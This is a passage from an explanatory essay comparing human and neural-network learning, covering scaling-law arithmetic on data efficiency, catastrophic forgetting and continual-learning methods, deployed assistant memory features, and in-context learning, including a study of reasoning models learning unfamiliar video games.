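Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data.

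The cost of training is roughly proportional to N times D. Suppose an engineer makes the network 1% larger and cuts the data by 1%, so that the cost stays the same. The size penalty falls by α% of its value and the data penalty rises by β% of its value. At the best split for a given budget, called the compute-optimal point, these changes cancel:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The size penalty is then β/α times the data penalty, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. Now let the network become infinitely large. The size penalty disappears, and we can reduce the data to some smaller amount D′ until the data penalty alone equals the old total:

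B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. An infinitely large network would therefore need between an eighth and a ninth of the data, which accounts for very little of the factor of 50,000.

Estimates of the exponents have changed since 2022. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the original data from a published graph and found that the first fit had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to models trained on a different collection of web text. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that model size and data interact, so increasing both helps more than the formula predicts. They raise the sum of the two penalties to a power k, with k below 1.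 The derivation above still works for their version, because k applies to the whole sum and cancels out.

| Fit | α | β | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, original formula, first set of models | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
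| Videau and colleagues, with interaction, first set | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, original formula, second set | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, with interaction, second set | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

Patel says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. This is true for every fit in the table, but not for all possible constants. With both exponents at 0.1, the saving would be about a thousandfold.

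The starting point matters more. The bound applies to models trained at the compute-optimal point, around 20 tokens per weight. Companies often use far more data, up to 2,000 tokens per weight, which is wasteful of data but allows a smaller model that is cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 16 trillion tokens, the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a size penalty of 0.173 and a data penalty of only 0.031. An infinitely large network could reach the same loss with about 175 times less data, or 91 billion tokens. This is a much bigger saving than Patel's factor of ten, but 91 billion tokens is still about 450 times what he thinks a person gets.

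A finite increase in the number of weights reduces the data needed by less. With the same constants, going from a compute-optimal model with 5 trillion weights to one with 100 trillion weights trained to the same loss would cut the data about fourfold. This also assumes that one synapse is equivalent to one weight, and nobody knows whether it is.

All these calculations apply the formula far outside the range of the models it was fitted to. A person with 100 trillion synapses and 200 million words has one word for every 500,000 synapses. Among the models that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, the five with the least data for their size had fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, and some of their losses were up to 70% higher than those of models with similar training budgets. The formula fitted those five badly. Videau and colleagues likewise found that its errors grow where size and data are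 most out of balance, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated to larger training budgets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concludes that the formula's advice on how to balance size and data is robust, but that conclusion doesn't cover what happens when one of them goes to infinity.

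I would therefore be wrong to treat 8.5 as a law of nature.

It describes networks trained in the standard way, on text they mostly see once, and the limit could be different if they were trained another way.

### Getting more from the same text

With a fixed amount of text, the standard method doesn't even reach the limit that the formula implies. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained models on 200 million tokens, Patel's figure for a human upbringing, with no limit on computation. Repeating the text helped for a few passes, then made the model worse because it began to fit accidental details of the text. Larger networks had the same problem, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

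The remedy was much stronger *weight decay*, which pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step. The largest models needed more than 30 times the usual amount. Performance then kept improving as networks grew, and the best single model did as well as the standard method would with 2.09 times as much data. Extrapolating the fitted curve to an infinitely large network gives a limit of 2.29 times.

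Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, called an *ensemble*, worked better still. Three models with 300 million weights each beat the predicted limit for a single infinitely large one, probably because text contains many clues to the next word and different models pick up different clues. Five models with 1.4 billion weights each gave the same benefit as 3.75 times as much data. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, and they predict from their curves that the advantage will persist beyond that. They also trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit.

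Q Labs claims a larger reduction in data from its *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a project that allows 100 million tokens and unlimited computation. In March 2026 the company announced that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion weights each, 18 billion in total, had performed as well as a standard model would with a billion tokens, ten times as much data. This result isn't directly comparable with the figure of 5.17, because the two projects use different standard models for comparison.

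Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, have since raised the saving to 12.9 times. Their method saves many versions of a model during one long run, raising and lowering the step size so that the versions differ. Each new version learns partly from the previous one's probabilities, and a final step calculates each version's weight in the average. With 256 passes through the text the saving was about 12 times, and 960 passes raised it only to 12.9.

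All these methods still use gradient descent, so the learning rule alone doesn't determine how much data a network needs. A big difference in data between people and networks is therefore poor evidence that brains don't estimate gradients. But even if a result from 100 million tokens carried over to trillions, a 12.9-fold saving would only reduce a 50,000-fold gap to about 4,000-fold.

### What would a fair comparison be?

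One of Patel's examples is driving, which a teenager can learn in about 20 hours, while self-driving car companies have needed vastly more. One objection is that the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. On this view, much of the gap comes from unfairly comparing an experienced person with an untrained network, or a large brain with a network small enough to run in a car. A car computer with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 32 billion weights at four bits each, and a brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. In the formula above, no amount of data removes the penalty for a small network.

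Patel anticipates the point about experience, and says that even with those 16 years included, the teenager has used at least a thousand times less data. Another reply is that if experience is the whole difference, engineers should be able to give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours of driving, and get a competent driver. This would be far easier than what the companies have done, yet nobody has managed it. Defenders of current methods answer that the resulting network might be too big for a car. That would explain why nobody sells one, but a large network in a data centre driving a simulated car would be enough to prove that experience is the difference.

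The same disagreement arises over practice in the learner's head. EfficientZero V2 (Wang et al., 2024) is a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan and to go back over old experience. It played 26 Atari games for about two hours each, which is a human amount of practice. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, its median score was 1.29. It beat the human score in only 15 of the games, and failed badly in some where rewards are rare.

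Two hours is the right figure for an engineer who is short of data and cares only about real play. A comparison with a brain should arguably count the imagined play too, since a person replaying a memory isn't taking in much else. By that standard, the longest run by Mandal and colleagues used 96 billion tokens rather than 100 million, because it went through the text 960 times. People may also rehearse unconsciously, and faster than real time, in which case the human totals are too low as well, by an amount that nobody has measured.

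Some of Patel's evidence avoids most of these difficulties because it concerns models that have already finished pretraining. He says that companies hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new professional skill, and that reinforcement learning may use hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would practise once or twice. These models already have general knowledge, so their lack of a childhood explains less of their need for examples. But the companies are paying for reliable performance across a whole profession, which may take far more examples than basic competence does. A pretrained model can also often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its prompt. A fair test would give a person and a pretrained model the same few examples of a skill that is new to both and measure how well each performs.

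## Why do networks forget when people go on learning?

A network forgets because training on a new task changes weights that earlier tasks may also depend on, and the new task's gradient contains no information about those tasks. Engineers usually avoid the problem by shuffling all the training data together. People have to learn things in whatever order they encounter them, but a child who learns to multiply can still add.

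### Forgetting with two weights

To see the problem in its smallest form, put two weights side by side, instead of in a row as in the earlier example:

output = w1 · x1 + w2 · x2

Task A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 1), and task B requires an output of 0 for the input (1, 0). The weights (0, 1) solve both.

Both weights start at 0, and the network trains on A alone. A's inputs are both 1, so the weights rise together until they reach (0.5, 0.5), which gives the correct output of 1. The network then trains on B alone. The output for B starts at 0.5, which is too high. B's second input is 0, so only w1 changes, and it falls to 0. The weights (0, 0.5) give the correct output for B, but A's output has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

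B's loss is the same at (0, 0.5) as at (0, 1), and gradient descent stops at whichever solution it reaches first. Training on A again moves the weights to (0.25, 0.75), and training on B again moves them to (0, 0.75). Each round halves the remaining error on A, so alternating the tasks moves the weights toward the shared solution at (0, 1), which training on each task once does not reach. After ten rounds, the error on A is below 0.001.

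The damage depends on how much the two inputs overlap. If training on B changes B's output by some amount, A's output changes by that amount times

(A's input · B's input) / (B's input · B's input)

where the dots are inner products. Here the ratio is 1/1, so lowering B's output by 0.5 also lowers A's by 0.5. If B's input had been (1, −1), the ratio would have been 0 and A would have been safe, whatever B's target. In *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026) develop a theory of this kind for deep, wide networks, in which measures of similarity between tasks predict how much the network forgets.

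Overlap between the inputs for different experiences causes interference, and it also allows a network to generalise. A learner that gave every experience its own separate set of inputs could avoid all forgetting, but learning about canaries would then teach it nothing about robins.

### A fast store and a slow learner

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that the brain combines two learning systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, in patterns of activity that overlap very little. The neocortex learns slowly, in overlapping patterns that capture what experiences have in common. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates what it has stored, which is called *replay*. The cortex learns a little from each repetition, mixed in with other memories, much as a network learns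 from shuffled training data.

One demonstration of this forgetting used a network that already knew about various plants and animals. Training it on penguins alone quickly taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims and can't fly, but damaged what it knew about other animals. When penguins were mixed in with the old examples, it learned about them more slowly, but with little damage to its earlier knowledge.

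People with damage to the hippocampus often lose memories of recent years while keeping older ones, which fits the idea that memories gradually become independent of it. Recordings from rats provide more direct evidence. *Reactivation of hippocampal ensemble memories during sleep* (Wilson and McNaughton, 1994) found that place cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept afterwards.

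Girardeau and colleagues (2009) tested whether replay matters for memory in *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory*. Replay happens largely during ripples, brief bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus. After each training session in a maze, the researchers used electrical pulses to interrupt the ripples in one group of rats. These rats were worse at learning which arms of the maze held food than rats that received the same pulses slightly later, outside the ripples.

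So ripples help memory, and replay is the obvious explanation. There is less evidence that replay mixes old memories with new ones, as the theory requires. A cortex that rehearsed only the day's events would forget older ones, just as the network did when it trained only on B. Experimenters mostly look for replay of places a rat has just visited, which reveals little about how often older memories are replayed.

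### How much do people forget?

People forget a great deal. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published the first careful measurements of forgetting in 1885, memorised lists of nonsense syllables and timed himself relearning them. Relearning took 58% less time than the original learning after a gap of 20 minutes, 34% less after a day and 21% less after a month. Meaningful material that people have studied for years lasts better. Harry Bahrick (1984) tested people who had learned Spanish at school and found that they lost much of it within about six years, but the rest changed little for decades.

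New learning interferes with old in people too, though the effect can be much larger in networks. Barnes and Underwood (1959) taught participants to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then taught them new adjectives for the same syllables. After 20 rounds with the second list, participants could still recall about half of the first. McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, gave a similar task to a network trained by backpropagation, which lost essentially all of the first list.

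The network also seems less forgetful when measured by Ebbinghaus's method. After training on B, the two-weight model gives the wrong answer for A, but relearning A starts with only half the original error. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Lampinen, 2026) describes several studies with a similar result in larger networks. The inner layers often still carry information about an old task after the network's answers have become useless, and retraining the output layer restores much of the performance. A network can therefore give wrong answers because its output layer no longer uses this information correctly, even though the information is still there.

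Even if interleaving protects shared weights in networks, it doesn't always help people, as Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) found in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*. Participants learned by trial and error which trees would grow well in each of two gardens. In one garden only the tree's leafiness mattered, and in the other only how branched it was. Some people practised one garden for a long block and then the other, while others switched between gardens at random. Everyone then took a test that mixed the gardens.

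The people who had practised in blocks did better, even though the test looked more like the mixed training. Standard deep networks, by contrast, forgot the first garden after blocked training and needed mixed training to learn both.

The participants' errors suggested that blocked practice had helped them keep the two rules apart. Blocked practice worked best for people who already tended to see leafiness and branching as separate features. Flesch and colleagues then let a network learn to represent the tree pictures, without labels, before it learned the rules. This network forgot less, though it didn't match people. So part of the human advantage may come from what people bring to the task, as it does with video games, rather than from a special protection against forgetting.

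People don't always learn better in blocks. Kornell and Bjork (2008) found that people learned to recognise painters' styles better when the paintings were interleaved. The garden experiment also involved only two tasks and a short delay, so it doesn't explain how people remember Spanish for decades.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network that goes on training can also become worse at learning anything new, which is called *loss of plasticity*. *The Plasticity Crisis in Continual Deep Learning* distinguishes this from forgetting, which is the loss of what the network has already learned. The row of two weights, w2 · w1 · x, shows an extreme case. If both weights reach 0, the whole gradient is 0, and gradient descent can't move them again, however large the error.

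Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) measured a milder form in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They turned the 1,000 categories of ImageNet into a long series of tasks, each to tell two categories apart. They reset the output layer before each task and tested the network only on the current one, so forgetting could not affect the score. With some settings, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network without hidden layers achieves. Over time, more of the hidden units stopped responding to anything, and the weights grew larger.

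Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, regularly gives new random weights to a small fraction of the least useful units. Networks trained this way went on learning well through thousands of tasks. The researchers concluded that continual learning needs a steady source of randomness as well as gradient descent.

That conclusion may be too broad for language models. In the same experiments, weight decay also reduced the problem, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. Lampinen points out that weight decay is already common, as is layer normalisation, which keeps the activity in each layer within a steady range. Some researchers think that abrupt switches between tasks exaggerate the effect, since the world usually changes more gradually.

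In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, one of Dohare's co-authors, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. But replacing units that do little makes room for new learning without protecting the units in use. In the example with tasks A and B, both weights were in use, so neither would have qualified for replacement.

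### Replay in language models

The most direct remedy for forgetting is to keep mixing old data with new, as the hippocampus does. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They took a model with 405 million weights, pretrained on English, and continued its pretraining on German. They replaced a quarter of the German data with old English text, and raised the step size before lowering it again. The model did about as well as one trained from scratch on all the data. When the new data was also English, replacing 5% of it with old text was enough.

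This makes updating a model much cheaper than rebuilding it, but the developer has to keep the old data and know which parts to replay, which isn't always possible. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) describes Bosch factories whose machines produce too much sensor data to store in full. The prediction models there had to work across 25 product configurations over five years. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. These methods can already save money on narrow, well-defined jobs, but that is still some way from an assistant that can learn any job.

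### Protecting old knowledge

Another approach restricts how the weights can change. In the two-weight model, the output on A depends only on the sum w1 + w2, so any change that keeps the sum fixed leaves that output the same. If training on B is limited to such changes, w1 falls from 0.5 to 0 while w2 rises from 0.5 to 1. The model then solves both tasks without training on A again.

Tasks A and B together fix both weights, so the network could learn a third task only by getting worse at A or B. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* traces this trade-off between protecting old knowledge and learning new things, known as the *stability–plasticity dilemma*, to Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s.

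Protecting weights one at a time is simpler but works less well here. Suppose we add an equal penalty for moving either weight away from 0.5. B's loss doesn't depend on w2, so w2 stays at 0.5, while w1 settles somewhere between 0 and 0.5. The model then gets both tasks partly wrong.

For language models, the most popular restriction is *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. A square block with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 LoRA adapter for that block has 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to adding sticky notes to a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

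Freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its old abilities, because the adapter still changes the output. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) showed how much this matters by teaching a model new facts and then asking it general questions of a kind it could answer before.

| What could change | Fall in the score on the old questions |
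|---|---|
| All the weights | 89% |
| A LoRA adapter | 71% |
| Only the memory slots most specific to the new facts | 11% |

The last method depends on a special layer with a large table of slots, and any piece of text uses only a few of them. Training changes the slots that the new facts use often and ordinary text uses rarely. The model learned the new facts as well as it did with the other methods. This is fairly similar to how the hippocampus stores memories in patterns that hardly overlap. It works because the new facts and ordinary text mostly use different slots, which keeps the inner product of their gradients small. But isolated facts are the easiest case, because a new skill may need to change weights that old skills use.

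### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

How much a network forgets also depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared fine-tuning on supplied answers with *on-policy* reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own current attempts. When both methods reached the same performance on a new task, reinforcement learning had done less damage to the model's other abilities.

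Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one wording with probability 0.4, correctly in another with probability 0.1, and wrongly with probability 0.5. Rewarding correct answers can raise the first two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, which keeps the ratio between them. Fine-tuning on answers that all use the second wording pushes them to 0 and 1. Both changes make the model always right, but the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, is 0.69 for the first change and 2.30 for the second.

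Shenfeld and colleagues found that a distance of this kind, measured on the new task alone, predicted how much the model forgot. They also found that rewards aren't essential to limiting forgetting. In a small test problem, they constructed a set of answers that kept the distance as low as possible, and a model fine-tuned on those answers forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original model, which on-policy learning tends to do by default.

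### Weights that change at different speeds

Google's *Nested Learning* (Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) changes the design of the network. Its experimental model, Hope, has blocks of weights that update at different rates, so some adapt quickly to the text the model is processing while others change slowly. This gives Hope a range of learning speeds, rather than the two of the hippocampus and cortex. Hope builds on an earlier Google design called Titans, in which, as Transformer explains, a small memory module updates its own weights in response to surprising input while the main model stays frozen.

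Hope models with up to 1.3 billion weights did somewhat better than comparable models on standard language tests. This is encouraging for the design, but the tests don't require a model to accumulate knowledge over months of use.

Lampinen thinks ordinary scaling has already removed much of the forgetting problem. Developers put large language models through pretraining, fine-tuning and several kinds of reinforcement learning in turn, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the last. He cites findings that larger and pretrained networks forget less, partly because their gradients for different tasks overlap less. Transformer, however, describes forgetting as inevitable as ever and mentions evidence that larger language models may forget more.

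Part of the disagreement could be about measurement, since a larger model has learned more and so can forget more. Lampinen's argument is persuasive for a few training stages that engineers have planned and tested, but less persuasive for thousands of small updates that nobody has checked.

Lampinen thinks the bigger gap is that models don't build on what they have learned. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better afterwards. Language models have been trained on an enormous number of tasks, but they still don't learn an unfamiliar field as efficiently or reliably as that experience would suggest.

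### What deployed systems do in late 2026

The main commercial assistants mostly store information as notes. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (October 2026) advertises an "Active Memory" that carries useful details from one conversation to the next, and doesn't mention changing the weights. According to Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, ChatGPT also remembers details about its users, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code keeps notes on their preferences. The software stores this text outside the model and adds it to the model's input when it seems relevant.

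The relevance isn't always obvious. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* complains that Claude sometimes ends an answer by explaining how a question about fruit flies relates to the user's job search.

A more basic limit is that notes can hold only what a model can put into words. In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, Lee describes giving ChatGPT part of an unpublished essay he had written in 2012. After nine paragraphs it named him as the author, but it couldn't identify anything specific in the text that had revealed this. It had learned his style in training, through changes to its weights. A model that can't explain how it recognises a writer can't write a note that would help it recognise a new one.

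Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether systems get better over a sequence of related tasks. The top entry on its leaderboard uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 and simply keeps its earlier experience in the model's context. Claude Code with the same model costs about a quarter more to run and gains exactly as much from experience, so elaborate note-taking is evidently not much of an advantage yet. These aren't the newest models, so the scores will probably rise.

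Some deployed models learn from use. Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, gives the example of Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and learns from which ones they accept. But it handles more than 400 million requests a day, and all of them train it to do the same thing. Patel knows of no model that learns different things for different users. The reason is that one person's sessions don't contain enough data for gradient descent.

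Even if forgetting were completely cured, companies might keep their models' weights frozen for other reasons. According to Transformer, malicious users could teach a model to be racist if every chat changed it. Separate weights for each user would also be expensive. And developers would have to keep testing a model for safety, because many evaluation and alignment methods assume that the model doesn't change, as Chan observes in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*.

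### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already suggested it was easier than it seemed.

By late November 2026, no major developer appears to have released a general assistant whose weights keep learning from each user's work. One of the closest results was in a preprint that month, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them. The best edit raised its accuracy on new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). But every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, as they must in continual learning.

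In the ordinary sense of the words, Douglas's prediction looks wrong, or at least premature. He could reply that a "satisfying" solution need not involve changing the model's weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes this case by comparing notes and long contexts to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping. If a frozen model with good notes did everything an experienced employee does, few customers would care where the learning was stored. But the notes are still clumsy, so it is hard to say that this approach has solved the problem either.

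### Learning on the job

Patel argues that learning from real work is the next big step. Much of what makes an employee useful is specific to the workplace, such as how its systems fit together and which mistakes people tend to make there. An AI lab doesn't have this knowledge, so it can't include it in a shared training run. Some skills, such as building a business or winning an election, also can't be practised a thousand times in parallel. Although 30–50% of a lab's computing power goes to serving users, this use does almost nothing to improve the models.

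He thinks the lessons must eventually be stored in the weights, because a complete record of experience would grow without limit, and because people seem to learn by compressing experience into intuitions. He finds *on-policy self-distillation* the most promising method. At the end of a long session, the model with the whole session in its context acts as the teacher, and the same model without the session is the student. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

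For example, suppose a company always releases software on Thursdays. Asked for the release day, the student might give "Thursday" a probability of 0.2 and the teacher 0.95. Training raises the student's probability without making the student memorise the transcript. Every token provides a target, as in pretraining. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it should also stay close to what it already knew.

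However, the teacher can pass on only what it learned, including its mistakes. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work alongside someone for a week, then absorb the lessons if the person gives it a thumbs up. A single thumbs up or thumbs down for a week's work can't separate the useful lessons from the false ones. Karpathy sees the same problem in reinforcement learning.

Patel also suggests "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practises there. This would let the model learn more from scarce experience, much as replay in the hippocampus may do for people. But he calls the idea speculative, since a workplace is far harder to simulate than a board game.

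He makes a strong case that frozen models waste valuable experience, but it is less clear that learning on the job has to come before other progress. Lampinen notes that a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but the model may still produce new insights in it.

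## Is what a language model learns during a conversation closer to human learning?

What a language model learns during a conversation is closer to human learning in speed but not in permanence. A model that reads a few examples of an unfamiliar rule can often apply the rule straight away, as a person can. But its weights don't change, so once those examples leave its context, the model is the same as it was before it read them.

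### How slow training produces a fast learner

This ability develops during pretraining, without anyone designing it in, because earlier text often helps to predict later text. Suppose each document in a training set records the flips of one coin. In half of the documents the coin lands heads 90% of the time, and in the other half 10% of the time. A network that ignores earlier flips can do no better than give heads a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A network that uses them can reduce the loss to about 0.33, so gradient descent gradually adjusts the weights so that the network keeps track of the flips.

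The weights are now frozen, and the network is given a new coin. Before the first flip, it gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the first flip lands heads, the odds are 9 to 1 that the coin favours heads, and the probability of heads on the next flip rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. A second head raises it to 0.89. The network learns most of what it can about the coin from two flips, although training it to do this may have taken thousands of documents. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn.

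The network learns quickly because training has narrowed the possibilities its predictions allow for. If the coin is fair, its predictions never settle at 0.5. Whenever there has been one more head than tails, it gives the next flip a 0.82 probability of heads, even after thousands of flips. In-context learning may therefore be quick on problems like those in the training data and poor on others, so a good test of it needs problems that are new to the model.

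### Can a frozen network take gradient steps?

A language model's learning during a conversation may itself work by gradient descent. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed this for a simple case in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). Most language models are *transformers*, networks whose main operation, *attention*, compares the current piece of text with earlier pieces and draws most on the ones that match.

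Suppose the context contains two examples of a hidden rule, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the model must give the output for 3. An ordinary learner could use the formula output = w · x, start with w at 0 and take one gradient step. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the two examples, its slope at w = 0 is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4), or −10. A step size of 0.2 then moves w to 2, so the output for 3 is 6.

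A simplified form of attention gets the same answer without storing w anywhere. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input and by that example's answer, then adds up the results: 3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4 = 30. Multiplying by 0.2, a number fixed in the frozen weights, gives 6. The two calculations always agree because they add up the same products:

x_new · (η Σ xᵢyᵢ) = η Σ (x_new · xᵢ) yᵢ

The left side is the prediction after one gradient step of size η from zero, and the right side is attention.

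Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers on problems of this kind and found that the transformers' answers closely matched those of gradient descent. Training by gradient descent can therefore produce a network that carries out gradient steps in its activity. But these networks used a simplified form of attention and were trained only on number problems.

In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Lingfeng Shen and colleagues took a real language model with 7 billion weights and compared putting examples in its context with training it on the same examples. The two changed the model's answers in different ways, and the order of the examples affected each differently. Large models may well learn from their context by methods other than gradient descent. The coin network, too, is easier to describe as weighing two hypotheses than as doing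 gradient descent.

### Evolution and a lifetime

Comparing pretraining with a child's education may be a mistake if pretraining produces the learner and the lessons come from the context. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues that gradient descent corresponds to evolution and in-context learning to what a person learns in a lifetime. Evolution and pretraining both slowly compress an immense amount of experience, while a person during a lifetime and a model during a conversation take in experience as it arrives, using a modest amount of energy. Buckman adds that, under certain assumptions, evolution changes a trait on average along the gradient of fitness, though backpropagation finds its gradient far more efficiently.

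This would make the data gap less puzzling, because a child's words would no longer be the counterpart of a model's training text.

The analogy fits less well in other respects. Buckman concedes that large models have more weights than human DNA could store, and that a model at the start of a conversation can do far more than a newborn. Much of that head start comes from the training text, which records what people learned during their lives. Children don't inherit that kind of knowledge, such as a grandparent's second language, through their genes. Pretraining therefore provides much of what humans get from childhood and school, as well as from evolution.

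A conversation is also very short compared with a human life. Some models can hold about a million tokens in context, or roughly 770,000 words. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in that many in 24 days. More importantly, what a person learns can last for decades because it changes her synapses.

Jacob Russin, Ellie Pavlick and Michael Frank instead compare in-context learning with *working memory*, the ability to hold a few things in mind for immediate use. Working memory is thought to depend more on ongoing neural activity than on new synaptic changes, so it seems a better match for learning that disappears with the context.

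### Blocks and mixtures

Russin and his co-authors also offer an explanation for why people learned the rules for two gardens better in blocks, but painters' styles better when the paintings were mixed.

*Human Curriculum Effects Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) reports both patterns in artificial networks. One task had a simple rule: each of an item's two features determined part of the answer. On this task, in-context learning worked better when related examples came in blocks, both in language models and in small transformers trained by meta-learning. When the task had no such rule and a network had to learn by changing its weights, mixing the examples worked better because it reduced catastrophic forgetting.

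One network can therefore show both human patterns, depending on whether it learns in context or in its weights. This doesn't establish that people have the same two mechanisms, because very different learners can respond similarly to the order of examples. The account also predicts that easy success during learning leads to poorer retention, because a network that solves a task in context makes few errors for gradient descent to correct.

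### Learning unfamiliar video games

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with eight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Both had to learn simple video games, in which coloured squares moved around a grid, without being told the rules. In one game, the player had to push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key and a door. In another, the player dug tunnels to steer lemmings away from danger.

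Each person played six games of nine levels each in a brain scanner, with a minute for each level. The study's total of twelve games includes six for each of two groups of participants, but the groups shared five games, so there were seven different games.

The models received each object's colour and position as text, along with the score and anything the player was carrying. The whole history stayed in their context, including their own reasoning. The researchers also tested two deep reinforcement learners, which had to learn each game by changing their weights. One was EfficientZero V2, the Atari-playing program, and the other was Double DQN, which learns which actions lead to reward without building a model of the game. Another program, EMPA, used Bayesian inference to work out which rules applied from a hand-written set of possible rules.

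The main measure was *discovery time*, the number of steps before the first win on a level. Botos and colleagues took logarithms of these times and calculated how far each player's distribution was from the human one. If they used natural logarithms, as seems likely from the reported medians, a distance of 0.28 means a typical difference of about 30%, and 3.07 means a factor of about 22.

| Player | Distance from human discovery times | Levels solved | Median steps for each later win on a level |
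|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 75% | 32 |
| Eight reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 11% to 65% | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 64% | 34 |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 28% | 189 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22 | no comparable figure | 40 |

In-context learning was much closer to human speed than training a model's weights from scratch on each game. But discovery times include only the levels that a player solved. The smallest model solved 11% of levels and still came closer to human times than DeepSeek V4-Flash, which solved 59%. Times close to human ones therefore don't show that a model learned well, because a model that solves only the easy levels can also have them.

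The percentages of levels solved have the opposite bias. A model had to win twice in a row to move on, so a model stuck on the third level also failed the next six. People moved on after a minute whatever happened, and their 75% apparently includes later levels they would not have reached under the models' rules.

The models also had some help from the prompt, which for the main results described how grid games generally work and gave hints about discovering rules. In a run without these hints, DeepSeek V3.2 spent much of its first 12,000 characters of reasoning trying to work out which object it controlled. It then pressed "up", saw the dark blue object move up, and concluded that it controlled that object. So the hints weren't essential in that case, but we can't tell from a single run how much they helped.

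Prior knowledge matters too, as it did for the people who played Dubey's disguised games. The reasoning models had probably read a lot about games with keys, doors and pushable boxes, while the reinforcement learners started with almost no knowledge. Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control for what was in the models' training text.

The models apparently had to reason in words about the history in their context to benefit much from it. When the researchers turned off this reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 went from solving 65% of levels to solving 18%, and none of the eight models solved more than 31%.

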